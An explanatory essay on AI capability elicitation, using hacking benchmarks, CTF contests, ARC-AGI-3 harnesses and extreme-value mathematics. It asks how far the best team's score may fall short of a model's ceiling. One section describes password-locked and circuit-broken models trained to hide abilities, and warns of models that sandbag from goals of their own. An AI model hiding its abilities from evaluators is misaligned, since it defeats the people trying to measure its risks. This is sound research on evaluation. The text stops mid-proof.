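# How far the best elicitation team's score falls short of the ceiling

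## Why several teams are asked to draw out what a model can do

Elicitation means getting the highest performance from an AI model after it has been trained. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists prompts that push the model to plan, outside tools such as a command line or a Python interpreter, picking the best of several answers, and agent software that lets the model act, look at the result and act again. Another technique is fine-tuning, a further round of training on similar tasks. A team's set-up is its combination of prompts, tools, agent software and budget, and the same model can score very differently in two set-ups.

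Governments and AI companies judge risks partly by what tests show a model can do, and a poor set-up makes the model look weaker than it is. One remedy is to let several teams work on the model independently and take the highest of their scores as evidence. That score will usually still fall short of the most the model could do, and it is hard to know by how much.

### From 5% to 100% with the same model

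Hacking tests are the clearest example, because a program can check the answer. In *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) generated programs of about 100 lines, each with a planted security flaw, and asked language models to exploit them. In the buffer-overflow tasks, the flaw lets overlong input spill into neighbouring memory, and the model had to find an input that made the program print a result it could not normally reach. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, averaged 0.05 on a scale where 1.0 is a pass. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models needed more work to become proficient at writing exploits.

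Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, objected to the test's format. The model received a whole source file and had to reply with one string. It could not write out any reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss. Glazunov and Brand gave it a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and an automatic check on whether the exploit had worked, and let it take up to 16 steps. With this setup, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 in one attempt and 1.00 in ten. With the original prompt, even twenty attempts raised the score only to 0.20.

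Small choices also affected the score. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, reached 0.26 with the new tools and twenty attempts. Glazunov and Brand then added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it, and the score rose to 0.72.

### Why a score is only a lower bound

Glazunov and Brand also reran the original prompt on GPT-4 Turbo and got 0.02, close to the published figure, so a change in the model does not explain these gains. The model could do the tasks all along, but the first test did not show it.

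If one set-up gets 71% out of a model, then the highest score that any set-up could get is at least 71%. If a team gets only 5%, either the model cannot do better or the team did not find the way to make it do better, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Low scores from ten different teams are better evidence of the model's limit than a low score from one, but they still don't prove that no set-up could do better.

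The lower bound holds only if the successes are real. In a second group of tasks, where the model had to crash a program, Glazunov and Brand first got a score of 0.76 from GPT-4 Turbo, then noticed that many of the programs contained an unintended and much easier way to crash. Without this shortcut, the score was 0.55. The original prompt scored 0.12 on the corrected tasks in a single attempt, so the gain was still large. Memorised answers, help from a human operator and luck can also inflate a score.

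The other often-cited case, InterCode-CTF, is usually described with a mistake. The benchmark has 100 capture-the-flag tasks from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. In each task, the solver has to recover a hidden string, the flag, for example by breaking a cipher or taking a program apart. According to Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, the benchmark's reported success rate with OpenAI's GPT-4o was up to 40%, and five weeks of elicitation raised it to 92%. But the 40% belongs to the older GPT-4, which solved 40 of the 100 tasks in 2023. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), who did the five weeks of work, report GPT-4o's own figures in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. They dropped 15 tasks, mostly because the web resources no longer existed. Of the remaining 85, GPT-4o in the basic set-up solved 26 with one attempt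 at each and 43 with ten.

Turtayev and colleagues then let the model write down a thought before each action, added a planning step, installed more tools and raised the limit from 10 turns to 30. With five attempts, GPT-4o solved 79 of the 85 tasks (92%). Its score therefore rose from about 50% to 92% with half as many attempts. The paper's headline figure of 95% needed a second model, o1-preview, to write the plans. The team suspected that some of the tasks had been in GPT-4o's training data, because an agent told to submit flags without solving anything still got nine right. This casts some doubt on the 92% as a measure of skill, but it is a weaker explanation for the gain, because GPT-4o could draw on the same memory in the basic set-up.

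Both cases are out of date, because AI systems have become far better at hacking since 2024. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top fifty teams in the 2026 picoCTF competition all solved every challenge, most plausibly because of AI help. The factor of twenty therefore can't be assumed to hold for a current model. The set-up still matters, though. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which the same model passed from about 20% to 80% of an 89-task benchmark, depending on which publicly ranked agent software it ran in.

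### Two competitions in March 2025

Turtayev, Petrov and Volkov work at Palisade Research, a group that studies the hacking abilities of AI systems. The group had shown that other teams missed a good deal of what models could do, so it had reason to suspect that any single team would, including its own. It therefore opened elicitation to outsiders.

The first event, *AI vs. Humans*, ran for 48 hours from 14 to 16 March 2025 on Hack The Box, a commercial platform for hacking practice. It had a prize pool of $7,500 and 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering, all solvable on the entrant's own machine. Petrov and Volkov chose the difficulty so that their agent, React&Plan, would solve about half. The second event, an AI track at Hack The Box's annual *Cyber Apocalypse* competition, ran from 21 to 26 March. It had 62 challenges of many kinds, and about two thirds required the agent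 to interact with a remote machine.

| Agent | *AI vs. Humans* (of 20) | *Cyber Apocalypse* (of 62) | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 | unknown for the contests |
| Palisade Claude Code | 19 | 5 | a Claude model |
| FCT | 19 | – | probably a Claude model |
| imperturbable | 19 | – | Claude, at least in part |
| Cyagent | 18 | – | unknown |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | – | unknown |
| Palisade React&Plan | 14 | 2 | GPT-4o and o1-preview in its 2024 design |
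| Palisade Aider | – | 3 | unknown |

From highest to lowest, the scores were 19, 19, 19, 19, 18, 14 and 14 in the first event and 20, 5, 3 and 2 in the second. Three of the four agents in the second event were Palisade's own, so only two teams were represented.

Hack The Box, the co-organiser, counts the AI teams in the first event differently from Palisade, though the best score is 19 on either count. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports eight AI teams, five with a score of 19 and a sixth with 18. Kearns and colleagues also report eight teams and five scores of 19, but apparently took these figures from Hack The Box, so they are not an independent check. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a better check because it entered Claude in the event. It reports that Claude solved 19 challenges and placed 30th overall and fourth among eight AI teams. In Palisade's table, however,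 the team ranked 30th is FCT, which is third among the AI agents. The table therefore seems to omit an AI team that finished higher, and the full list of scores was probably five 19s, one 18 and two 14s.

In the first event, the outside teams did not beat Palisade's own best entry. Palisade's React&Plan agent solved 14 challenges, and an evaluator with only that agent would have missed five that others could do. But Palisade also entered Claude Code, Anthropic's off-the-shelf coding agent, with a prompt for this kind of contest, and it matched the best outside team. CAI and imperturbable both solved 19, though CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their agent and imperturbable's developer had spent 17.

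The second event makes a much better case for asking several teams. Palisade had not built its software to interact with remote machines, and its three agents solved 5, 3 and 2 challenges, while CAI solved 20. Running those three agents again would hardly have revealed the problem, because they shared it. Even 20 is a lower bound, since *CAI* (2025) reports that the developers switched their agent off after three hours, in an event that lasted days.

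In both lists, the agents did not all use the same model, so the scores reflect differences between models as well as between teams. React&Plan's published design relied on OpenAI models, several other entrants used Claude, and nobody has said what the rest used. Differences between models can be large. In a separate experiment, the CAI developers gave seven models the same simple agent, with one prompt and one command-line tool, and set each the same 23 challenges. The models solved 19, 14, 13, 13, 11, 10 and 8, a wider spread than in the *AI vs. Humans* list.

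Later contests have drawn more teams. OODA Loop's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes NeuroGrid, where 120 AI-agent teams attempted at least one of 36 challenges. People oversaw those agents, however, so the scores partly reflect human effort. An evaluator who wants independent teams working on one particular model can more realistically expect three to ten.

### The scores as draws from a distribution

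In a cleaner exercise, every team would get the same model, the same tasks and the same limits on time and money. The n teams that take part are a sample from a larger population of teams that might have taken part, so each score is a draw from that population's score distribution, F. Written as a cumulative distribution, F(x) is the share of the population that would score x or less. If a quarter of the population would score above 90%, then F(90%) = 0.75.

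We also assume that the draws are independent, so once F is known, knowing one team's result doesn't help predict another's. This is an idealisation, because real teams borrow each other's tools and are often invited to take part.

The order statistics are the n scores sorted from lowest to highest, so the n-th is the best score, M_n. For *Cyber Apocalypse* they are 2, 3, 5 and 20, and M_4 = 20.

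The distribution of the best score follows in one step. M_n is at most x exactly when every one of the n scores is at most x. Each has probability F(x) of that, and for independent draws the probabilities multiply:

P(M_n ≤ x) = F(x)^n

In the population where a quarter of teams would score above 90%, the chance that nobody does is 0.75³ = 0.42 with three teams, 0.24 with five and 0.06 with ten, so ten teams are very likely to produce at least one such score. If only one team in fifty could score that high, F(90%) would be 0.98, and ten teams would all miss with probability 0.82. Whether ten teams are enough for a thorough search therefore depends on how common high-scoring teams are in the population.

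The expectation of a quantity, written E, is its average over many repetitions of the whole exercise with fresh teams each time. Suppose half the population of teams scores 14 and the other half scores 19. A single team's expected score is 16.5. The best score from two teams is 14 only if both score 14, which happens a quarter of the time, so E[M_2] = 17.75. With three teams, the expected best score is 18.375.

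No team in this toy population can score above 19. This limit is the team ceiling, c, which need not equal the test's maximum score or the most the model could do in any set-up. The expected shortfall, E[c − M_n], is the average gap between c and the best score. Here it is 2.5 for one team, 1.25 for two and 0.625 for three. It halves with each new team because half the population is exactly at the ceiling, and real populations are unlikely to have so many teams there. How fast does the shortfall shrink when teams close to the ceiling are rare?

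The question of how quickly the shortfall shrinks takes F as known, but an evaluator has only a handful of scores. In *AI vs. Humans* the leading agents tied at 19, one short of a perfect score, which might mean that the teams had found nearly everything there was to find. In *Cyber Apocalypse* the winner solved four times as many challenges as the runner-up, which might mean that much more remained. Whether so few scores can justify either conclusion is a separate and harder problem.

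## Three things "the ceiling" can mean

An agent that solves 19 of 20 challenges is one short of a perfect score. But 19 may also be the most any team would have got out of its model, or even the most the model could do in any set-up. The size of the shortfall depends on which of these three limits we measure from.

The scale limit is the highest score the test can record, usually 100%. It is a property of the test, so it is the same for a weak model as for a strong one. The team ceiling, c, was 19 in the earlier toy population. In general it is the upper endpoint of a stated population's score distribution, the smallest x for which F(x) = 1. The model ceiling is the highest score that any set-up could get from the model, including set-ups nobody has yet thought of. Leaving luck in the scoring aside, they stand in a fixed order:

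M_n ≤ c ≤ model ceiling ≤ scale limit

An evaluator sees M_n, knows the scale limit, and usually wants one of the two in the middle.

Taken literally, "any set-up" makes the model ceiling useless. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, describes a set-up that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human players' moves, with no contribution from the model. Similarly, if a program checks every answer and attempts are unlimited, random typing will eventually produce a hidden flag. The model ceiling is therefore useful only if we exclude set-ups that contain the answers and limit the resources a set-up may use.

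How much human help to exclude is partly a matter of choice. Riegler and colleagues built a bug-finding pipeline around a model with 1.2 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and it found all nine flaws planted in a program. Without the handcrafted parts, which included a collection of ready-made exploits, the model found none that a crash test could confirm. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI-3, has proposed a strict rule. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out software that was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. That rule suits comparisons between models. An evaluator of hacking risk should probably exclude only set-ups that already contain the solutions, because an attacker is free to build tools for one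 kind of target.

### Why more teams reach only the team ceiling

As n grows, the best of n independent scores converges to c, the upper endpoint of the distribution they come from. No team can score above c. For any score x below c, some share of the population would beat x, so F(x) is less than 1, and F(x)^n, the chance that none of the n teams beats x, shrinks towards zero. If one team in twenty would come within a point of c, the chance that no team does is 0.60 with ten teams but only 0.006 with a hundred.

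The next premise is true by definition, because F contains only the scores that teams in the population would reach using methods they would try within their limits.

The last premise is that some method that no team in the population would try would do better. If so, the model ceiling lies above c, and adding more teams of the same kind will never close the gap. Suppose a trick would lift the model from 80% to 95%, but no team in the population would try it. Then F(80%) = 1, and since 1^n = 1 for any n, even the best of ten thousand teams would score no higher than 80%.

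Whether this last premise is true depends on the model and the population of teams. If the population is varied enough to include a team that would try the best method, the team ceiling and the model ceiling are the same.

### Before step-by-step prompting

People now routinely tell models to write out their reasoning before answering, but someone had to discover that this helps. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the technique began as an external set-up around OpenAI's GPT-3, and OpenAI later built the idea into its model o1. GPT-3 came out in 2020, and the paper that made the technique famous followed in 2022.

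Suppose ten teams tested GPT-3 on arithmetic problems in 2021 and all scored just under 40%, when step-by-step prompting would have given 70%. Step-by-step prompting doesn't change the trained model, so the model's ceiling was already at least 70%. A hundred more teams using the same 2021 methods would still have scored near 40%.

Somebody in 2021 might have hit on the method. If one team in a thousand would have done so, the team ceiling was 70% after all, and the expected shortfall was about 30 points. If no team would have, the expected shortfall was only a point or so. The evaluator can't tell from ten scores which is the case, because even if one team in a thousand would find the method, all ten would miss it with probability 0.999^10 = 0.99, and the evaluator would almost certainly see the same scores.

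### An ability behind a password

Researchers can also create the gap on purpose. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. This is a good test of elicitation because someone who knows the password can measure what the model can really do.

They used two kinds of model, password-locked and circuit-broken. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which uses the same two kinds, explains the difference. A password-locked model is fine-tuned to answer correctly when a password is present and incorrectly when it is absent. A circuit-broken model is trained further so that its internal activations, the numbers it computes between question and answer, also differ when the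 password is absent. This is meant to make the ability harder to recover.

Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which alters a model's activations while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but steering failed. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Combining techniques seemed to help, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever an evaluator has the access to do it.

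Now suppose that ten teams can only send prompts to a circuit-broken model on a coding task. All ten might score 5%. If every other team in the population would also score 5%, then c is 5%, a single team is enough to reach it, and the expected shortfall is zero. The model ceiling might still be 60%, even though the zero spread between teams looks like excellent evidence that they have found the limit. A team could reach 60% just by adding the password to the same prompt, but none would guess the password.

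One team allowed to fine-tune the model could help more here than a hundred teams without that permission. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good example solutions can often restore a locked ability, even when the examples cover only a narrow range of tasks. Without examples, an evaluator who can judge the model's answers can often restore the ability with reinforcement learning, which rewards the better answers, but this is less reliable.

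The list of techniques that work also keeps growing. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) disputes the claim that steering fails, and presents a way of editing activations that does as well as fine-tuning on password-locked models but recovers nothing on circuit-broken ones. So a team that could edit activations but not fine-tune would have had a lower ceiling in 2025 than in 2026 with the same password-locked model.

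All these models are artificial, so they don't show how often a real model hides an ability. They may also make the problem look too easy. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from a model that underperforms because of goals it has developed or its own reasoning during the test. But the experiments do show that teams can agree perfectly and still miss a large hidden ability.

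### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

A large gap can also arise when nobody has hidden anything. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark includes no instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and goal of each game by playing. The score depends on how many levels the model completes and how many actions it takes compared with a human player.

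ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses (the software around a model). The Standard harness is the same minimal interface for every company's model, and it carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing long tasks, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

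| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost (nearest $1,000) | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,000 | 98.4% | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,000 | 98.4% | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |

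If teams all used the Standard harness and differed only in the reasoning effort they chose, their scores would run from 17.5% to 62.7%, going by these results. Their ceiling would be about 62.7% however many teams took part, though the wide spread might well lead an evaluator to think they had explored the options thoroughly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beats Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

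ARC Prize tests on a single run, so the individual figures are somewhat uncertain. But chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, because all six adapter scores are higher than all six Standard scores. ARC Prize designed the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and regards the two harnesses as ways to answer different questions. The 62.7% is therefore not a failed attempt at elicitation. One organisation ran both harnesses, so the gap is not a difference between teams.

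The method behind the higher score was rather ordinary. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had reported that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two settings it already used in its own products, one to retain the reasoning and one to condense old messages. This raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, so ARC Prize's own Astra runs, on non-public games, are the better evidence.

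Astra's model ceiling on this test must lie between 99.9% and 100%, so there is almost no shortfall to measure. The scale limit is now the problem, because even a much stronger model could score only 0.1 points higher.

Claude Opus 5 shows a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. It scored about 30% in ARC Prize's test. NVIDIA reports 100% on the 25 public games with the same model inside its own agent system, and Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports almost as much with different software. Both scores are self-reported, on games that the builders could study beforehand, and NVIDIA cautions against using the difference to measure how much its system added.

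### A ceiling for a stated budget

The team ceiling also depends on the teams' budget B, which includes money, working time, tools and inference compute (the computing power a model uses while it runs). A team with a bigger budget can leave the extra unused, so the ceiling c(B) can't fall as B grows. But an individual team's score can fall. In the Standard harness, Astra did worse with low reasoning effort than with none. The highest score also doesn't have to be the most expensive, since every run in the adapter cost less than any run in the Standard harness.

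Whether a score exists at all can still depend on the budget. ARC Prize's written testing policy caps an evaluation at $10,000 per run, and each of the twelve Astra results cost more than that. A team keeping to the cap would have had to stop early or find a cheaper way to run the model.

Other limits, such as a cap on actions, are easier to overlook. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared agent software from different teams on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, allowing at most 500 actions per game. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the paper's own system scored 42.4% and a rival's scored 39.0%. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the paper's system scored 41.2% and another rival's scored 45.1%. At best, these scores indicate a ceiling under the 500-action limit, so they don't show that the models would top out near 45% without it.

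A dollar figure alone describes a budget poorly. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing the app and the rest on checking whether Apple had approved it. Another team with the same budget and a less wasteful way to check would have had far more to spend on the task itself. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting measures that account for effort, such as the success rate per dollar, alongside the best result.

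Few papers give even the basic settings. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited academic papers that test language models and found that only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. They argue that a capability claim that leaves out the set-up is only a claim about a test configuration. The same is true of a claim about a ceiling. "This model can't get above 70%" is too vague to test. To be specific enough to disprove, the claim has to state who is trying and with what resources, as in "No team of three experienced engineers with six weeks, $20,000 and no fine-tuning access would get above 70%."

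### What a particular misuser could reach

Evaluators often want to know what a certain class of misuser could get from the model. AISI calls these people threat actors and uses elicitation experiments to model them. They differ in their skill with elicitation techniques, in how well they know the subject, and in how much computing power they have. They need subject knowledge to write good prompts and judge the output, and computing power to run demanding methods such as teams of cooperating agents. Skill, knowledge and computing power each limit the set-ups a person could use, so each class of threat actor has its own score distribution with its own upper endpoint.

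That endpoint can be above or below the team ceiling. Expert teams with a month to work will probably get more out of a model than a lone amateur. A state agency that has stolen the model can fine-tune it for as long as it likes, and may get more out of it than expert teams who could only send prompts.

The team ceiling can be the right target even when it lies far below the model ceiling, as in the password case. If the sampled teams resemble the misusers in skill, knowledge and resources, the team ceiling is the most that those misusers could reach. The model ceiling would then exaggerate the danger, because reaching it would take a method that nobody will ever use.

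I think this reply is right as far as it goes, but the resemblance is hard to achieve. There may be far more misusers than teams. If one person in a thousand would find a dangerous method, ten teams have about a 1% chance of finding it, while 5,000 misusers have a chance of over 99%. This is a reason to care about the team ceiling as well as the best score that ten teams happened to get.

Methods also spread. Strands Agents published the code for its system, and any of OpenAI's customers can switch on the two settings that raised its scores. Next year's amateurs may start with a set-up that took an expert team months to build this year, so a population that resembles the misusers when the test is run may soon stop doing so. If the model runs on a company's own servers, the company can repeat the test as methods improve and restrict access if the results get worse. It can't restrict access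 once people have downloaded the model, so the model ceiling is then the safer target, even though no sample of today's teams can show where it is.

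## How the expected shortfall shrinks as teams are added

Adding teams can close only the gap between the best team's score and the team ceiling, c. In the toy population where half the teams score 14 and half score 19, each new team halves the expected shortfall. When few teams get close to the ceiling, the shortfall shrinks much more slowly, and in some populations it would still be large with a thousand teams.

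### From F to the expected shortfall

We can average a quantity that is never negative by adding up the chances that it reaches each size. If the shortfall is a whole number of points, its average is the chance that it is at least 1 point, plus the chance that it is at least 2, and so on, because a shortfall of 3 points counts once in each of the first three terms. If the shortfall can take any value from zero up, the sum becomes the area under the curve that plots the chance of reaching each size against that size.

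The best score is at least t points below the ceiling exactly when all n teams score c − t or less. For independent draws, the chance of this is F(c − t)^n. Adding up over every t gives

E[c − M_n] = ∫ F(x)^n dx

where x runs from the lowest possible score up to c. In the toy population, F(x) is 0.5 everywhere between 14 and 19, so the area is 5 × 0.5^n, which agrees with the earlier figures.

With ten teams, F(x)^10 is 0.001 at a score that half the population would beat, so scores that low add almost nothing to the expected shortfall. At a score that only one team in twenty would beat, F(x)^10 is still 0.60. The expected shortfall therefore depends mainly on the width of the range just below c that few teams reach.

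### Evenly spread scores

Suppose the population's scores are spread evenly across a range of width w that ends at c. Then F(x) rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, and the expected shortfall, which is the area under F(x)^n, is w/(n + 1). The same result follows without calculus, because the n scores cut the range into n + 1 gaps with the same average length, and the shortfall is the top gap.

*On the Expectations of Maxima of Sets of Independent Random Variables* (Tokarev and Borovkov, 2009) gives the same result for machines. A system of n parallel components runs until the last one fails, so its lifetime is the largest of n lifetimes. If the component lifetimes are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the system lasts 1 − 1/(n + 1) on average.

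If team scores are uniformly distributed between 50% and 90%, the expected shortfall is 20 percentage points with one team, 10 with three, 6.7 with five and 3.6 with ten.

But a group of teams can have a smaller expected shortfall and still have a lower expected best score. Tokarev and Borovkov also compare a wide even range with a narrow one inside it. Suppose erratic teams' scores are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and steady teams' scores from 70% to 80%. One steady team is expected to score 75%, and one erratic team 50%. With three teams of each kind, the expected best score is 77.5% for the steady teams and 75% for the erratic ones. With four, it is 78% for the steady teams and 80% for the erratic ones. The four steady teams still have the smaller expected shortfall, 2 points compared with 20, because their ceiling is 80% and the erratic teams' ceiling is 100%.

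### When near-ceiling scores are rare

Even spacing is a generous assumption, because it makes scores near the ceiling as common as scores anywhere else. We can relax it with a single number, the tail exponent α. Let the chance that a team scores within t of the ceiling be

P(c − X ≤ t) = (t/w)^α, for t between 0 and w,

where X is one team's score. Even spacing is the case α = 1. The chance that a team lands in the top tenth of the range is then one in ten. With α = 2 it is one in a hundred, and with α = 5 it is one in 100,000. (The value of α depends on how hard the last few points are to get and how the teams differ in skill.)

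Write S_n for the expected shortfall with n teams. Here it is the integral of (1 − (t/w)^α)^n from t = 0 to w, and integrating by parts turns this into

S_n = nα ∫ (t/w)^α · (1 − (t/w)^α)^(n−1) dt

Since (t/w)^α is the same as 1 − (1 − (t/w)^α), the integral on the right equals S_(n−1) − S_n. So S_n = nα(S_(n−1) − S_n), which rearranges to

S_n = S_(n−1) · n/(n + 1/α)

With no teams the integral is simply w, so we start from w and multiply by one such factor for each team:

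E[c − M_n] = w · ∏ k/(k + 1/α), for k = 1 to n

For α = 2 and three teams, the expected shortfall is w × (1/1.5) × (2/2.5) × (3/3.5) ≈ 0.46w. The table gives the expected shortfall as a share of w.

| Tail exponent | 1 team | 3 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams | 100 teams | 1,000 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| α = 2 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
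| α = 5 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

On a range of 40 points, going from three teams to ten cuts the expected shortfall from 10 points to 3.6 if α = 1. If α = 5, the same increase cuts it only from 28 points to 23, and even a thousand teams would leave a shortfall of about 9 points.

The exponent can also be below 1, in which case teams' scores cluster near the ceiling. With α = 1/2, the product simplifies to 2w/((n + 1)(n + 2)), so the expected shortfall with ten teams is only 1.5% of the range.

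### The rate for many teams

Few real populations will follow a power law across their whole range, but when there are many teams the power law only has to hold near the ceiling, because F(x)^n is close to zero everywhere else. It is enough that, for small t, a team's chance of scoring within t of the ceiling is about K·t^α, where the constant K sets how common such scores are.

Near the ceiling, F(c − t) is then about 1 − K·t^α, which is close to e^(−K·t^α) when t is small. Raising this to the power n and finding the area gives

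E[c − M_n] ≈ Γ(1 + 1/α) · (Kn)^(−1/α)

The gamma function, Γ, extends factorials to numbers between the integers. It has little effect here, because Γ(1 + 1/α) lies between 0.88 and 1 for every α of at least 1.

A rough argument in *Extremes and Records* (Sabhapandit, 2019) explains the rest of the formula. The best of n draws tends to land near the score that a single draw has a 1/n chance of beating. Setting K·t^α equal to 1/n and solving for t gives (Kn)^(−1/α). The lecture notes derive the same rate in full and show that the distribution of the rescaled shortfall approaches a Weibull distribution as n grows.

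Halving the expected shortfall takes about 2^α times as many teams. An evaluator with ten teams would need 21 if α = 1, about 42 if α = 2 and about 340 if α = 5. The exponent therefore matters far more than any realistic increase in the number of teams, n.

With few teams, the rule slightly overestimates the expected shortfall. For three teams, it gives 0.33w when α = 1 (the exact value is 0.25w) and 0.74w when α = 5 (the exact value is 0.71w).

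### How much one exercise can differ from the average

The shortfalls so far are averages over many repetitions, but an evaluator runs the exercise once. With five teams and α = 1, the shortfall exceeds a fraction d of the range w only if all five teams are more than that far below the ceiling, which has probability (1 − d)^5. This probability is 0.95 when d is 0.01 and 0.05 when d is 0.45, so the middle 90% of shortfalls runs from 1% to 45% of w, with an average of 17%.

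If scores are spread evenly between 50% and 90%, the best of five teams falls between 0.4 and 18 points short of the ceiling in the middle 90% of cases. Two evaluators could each hire five teams from this population and get best scores of 89% and 75%, even if neither made a mistake. With ten teams, the middle 90% of shortfalls narrows to between 0.5% and 26% of w, the width of the score range.

A larger exponent α raises both ends of the interval. For five teams, it runs from 10% to 67% of w when α = 2, and from 40% to 85% when α = 5. Even a lucky group of five will probably fall well short of the ceiling when α = 5.

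### Why each added team is expected to gain less

When one more team joins n others, the expected best score rises by the difference between two areas:

S_n − S_(n+1) = ∫ F(x)^n (1 − F(x)) dx

For any score x, the expression inside the integral is the chance that none of the first n teams beats x and the new team does. For the team after that, it is F(x)^(n+1) (1 − F(x)), which is the same thing multiplied by another F(x). Since F(x) is less than 1 below the ceiling, the next gain has to be smaller. The difference between the two gains is

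∫ F(x)^n (1 − F(x))² dx

which is positive unless every team in the population gets the same score. We have assumed nothing here about the shape of F. Papadatos (2016), in *On sequences of expected maxima and expected ranges*, proves that the pattern continues, so that the gains also shrink by less and less each time. Tokarev and Borovkov prove diminishing gains even when the teams come from several populations with different score distributions.

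The chance that a new team improves on the best score falls as teams are added, but in a single exercise the last team may still bring the largest improvement. With ten independent teams and no ties, each team is equally likely to be the best, so the tenth beats the other nine with probability 1/10 for any F.

The proof also applies only to the best score. An evaluator might care about the second-best score instead, because they don't trust a result until a second team has matched it. Suppose one team in a hundred would score 90% and the rest 50%. The chance that at least two teams score 90% is 0.01% with two teams, 0.03% with three and 0.06% with four, so at first each added team raises the chance by more than the one before. According to *Concavity and Convexity of Order Statistics in Sample Size* (2021), gains in the second-best score also diminish if F meets a further condition, which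 the normal distribution does.

### When to stop adding teams

Nelson (1959) studied much the same problem in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, which modelled how many competing development projects the US Air Force should run side by side. Parallel projects looked most worthwhile when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, didn't know which approach was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system.

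*An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing* (Dahan and Mendelson, 2001) is closer to the calculation here. It treats a firm's product ideas as draws from a distribution of profits, and uses extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest of many draws, to work out how many ideas to test. That number depends on the cost of a test, the spread of profits and the shape of the distribution's upper tail.

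Elicitation has the same structure, but I don't think an evaluator can use the same stopping rule. A firm profits from the best idea it has found, so it can reasonably stop when the next test would cost more than its expected gain. An evaluator wants to know how far the best score is from c, and a small expected gain from the next team is poor evidence that the distance is small.

In the power-law family, the gain expected from the next team is S_n/((n + 1)α + 1). Suppose five teams have already worked on a test with a 40-point range. The sixth is expected to add 0.95 points if α = 1, 1.1 if α = 2 and 0.84 if α = 5. These gains are almost the same, and all look too small to justify paying for another team. But the expected shortfall after five teams is 6.7 points if α = 1, 15 if α = 2 and 26 if α = 5. An evaluator would therefore learn very little about the ceiling even from knowing the expected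 gain exactly, and it is hard to estimate from a few scores.

### A bound from the mean and standard deviation

Without knowing α, we can still limit how high the best score is expected to be. We need only the population's mean, μ, and its standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely scores vary around the mean. For any score distribution,

E[M_n] ≤ μ + σ(n − 1)/√(2n − 1)

Two papers in the same 1954 journal issue established bounds of this kind. *Universal Bounds for Mean Range and Extreme Observation* (Hartley and David, 1954) bounded the expected largest value for any distribution with a given standard deviation. *The Maxima of the Mean Largest Value and of the Range* (Gumbel, 1954) extended earlier work on symmetrical distributions to all continuous distributions.

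The proof is short. Line up the population from worst to best, and let Q(u) be the score of the team a fraction u of the way along, so that Q(0.5) is the median. One randomly chosen team is equally likely to come from anywhere in the line. The best of n teams comes from position u with density n·u^(n−1), which concentrates near the top. Its expected score is therefore the integral of n·u^(n−1)·Q(u) from 0 to 1, and subtracting the mean gives

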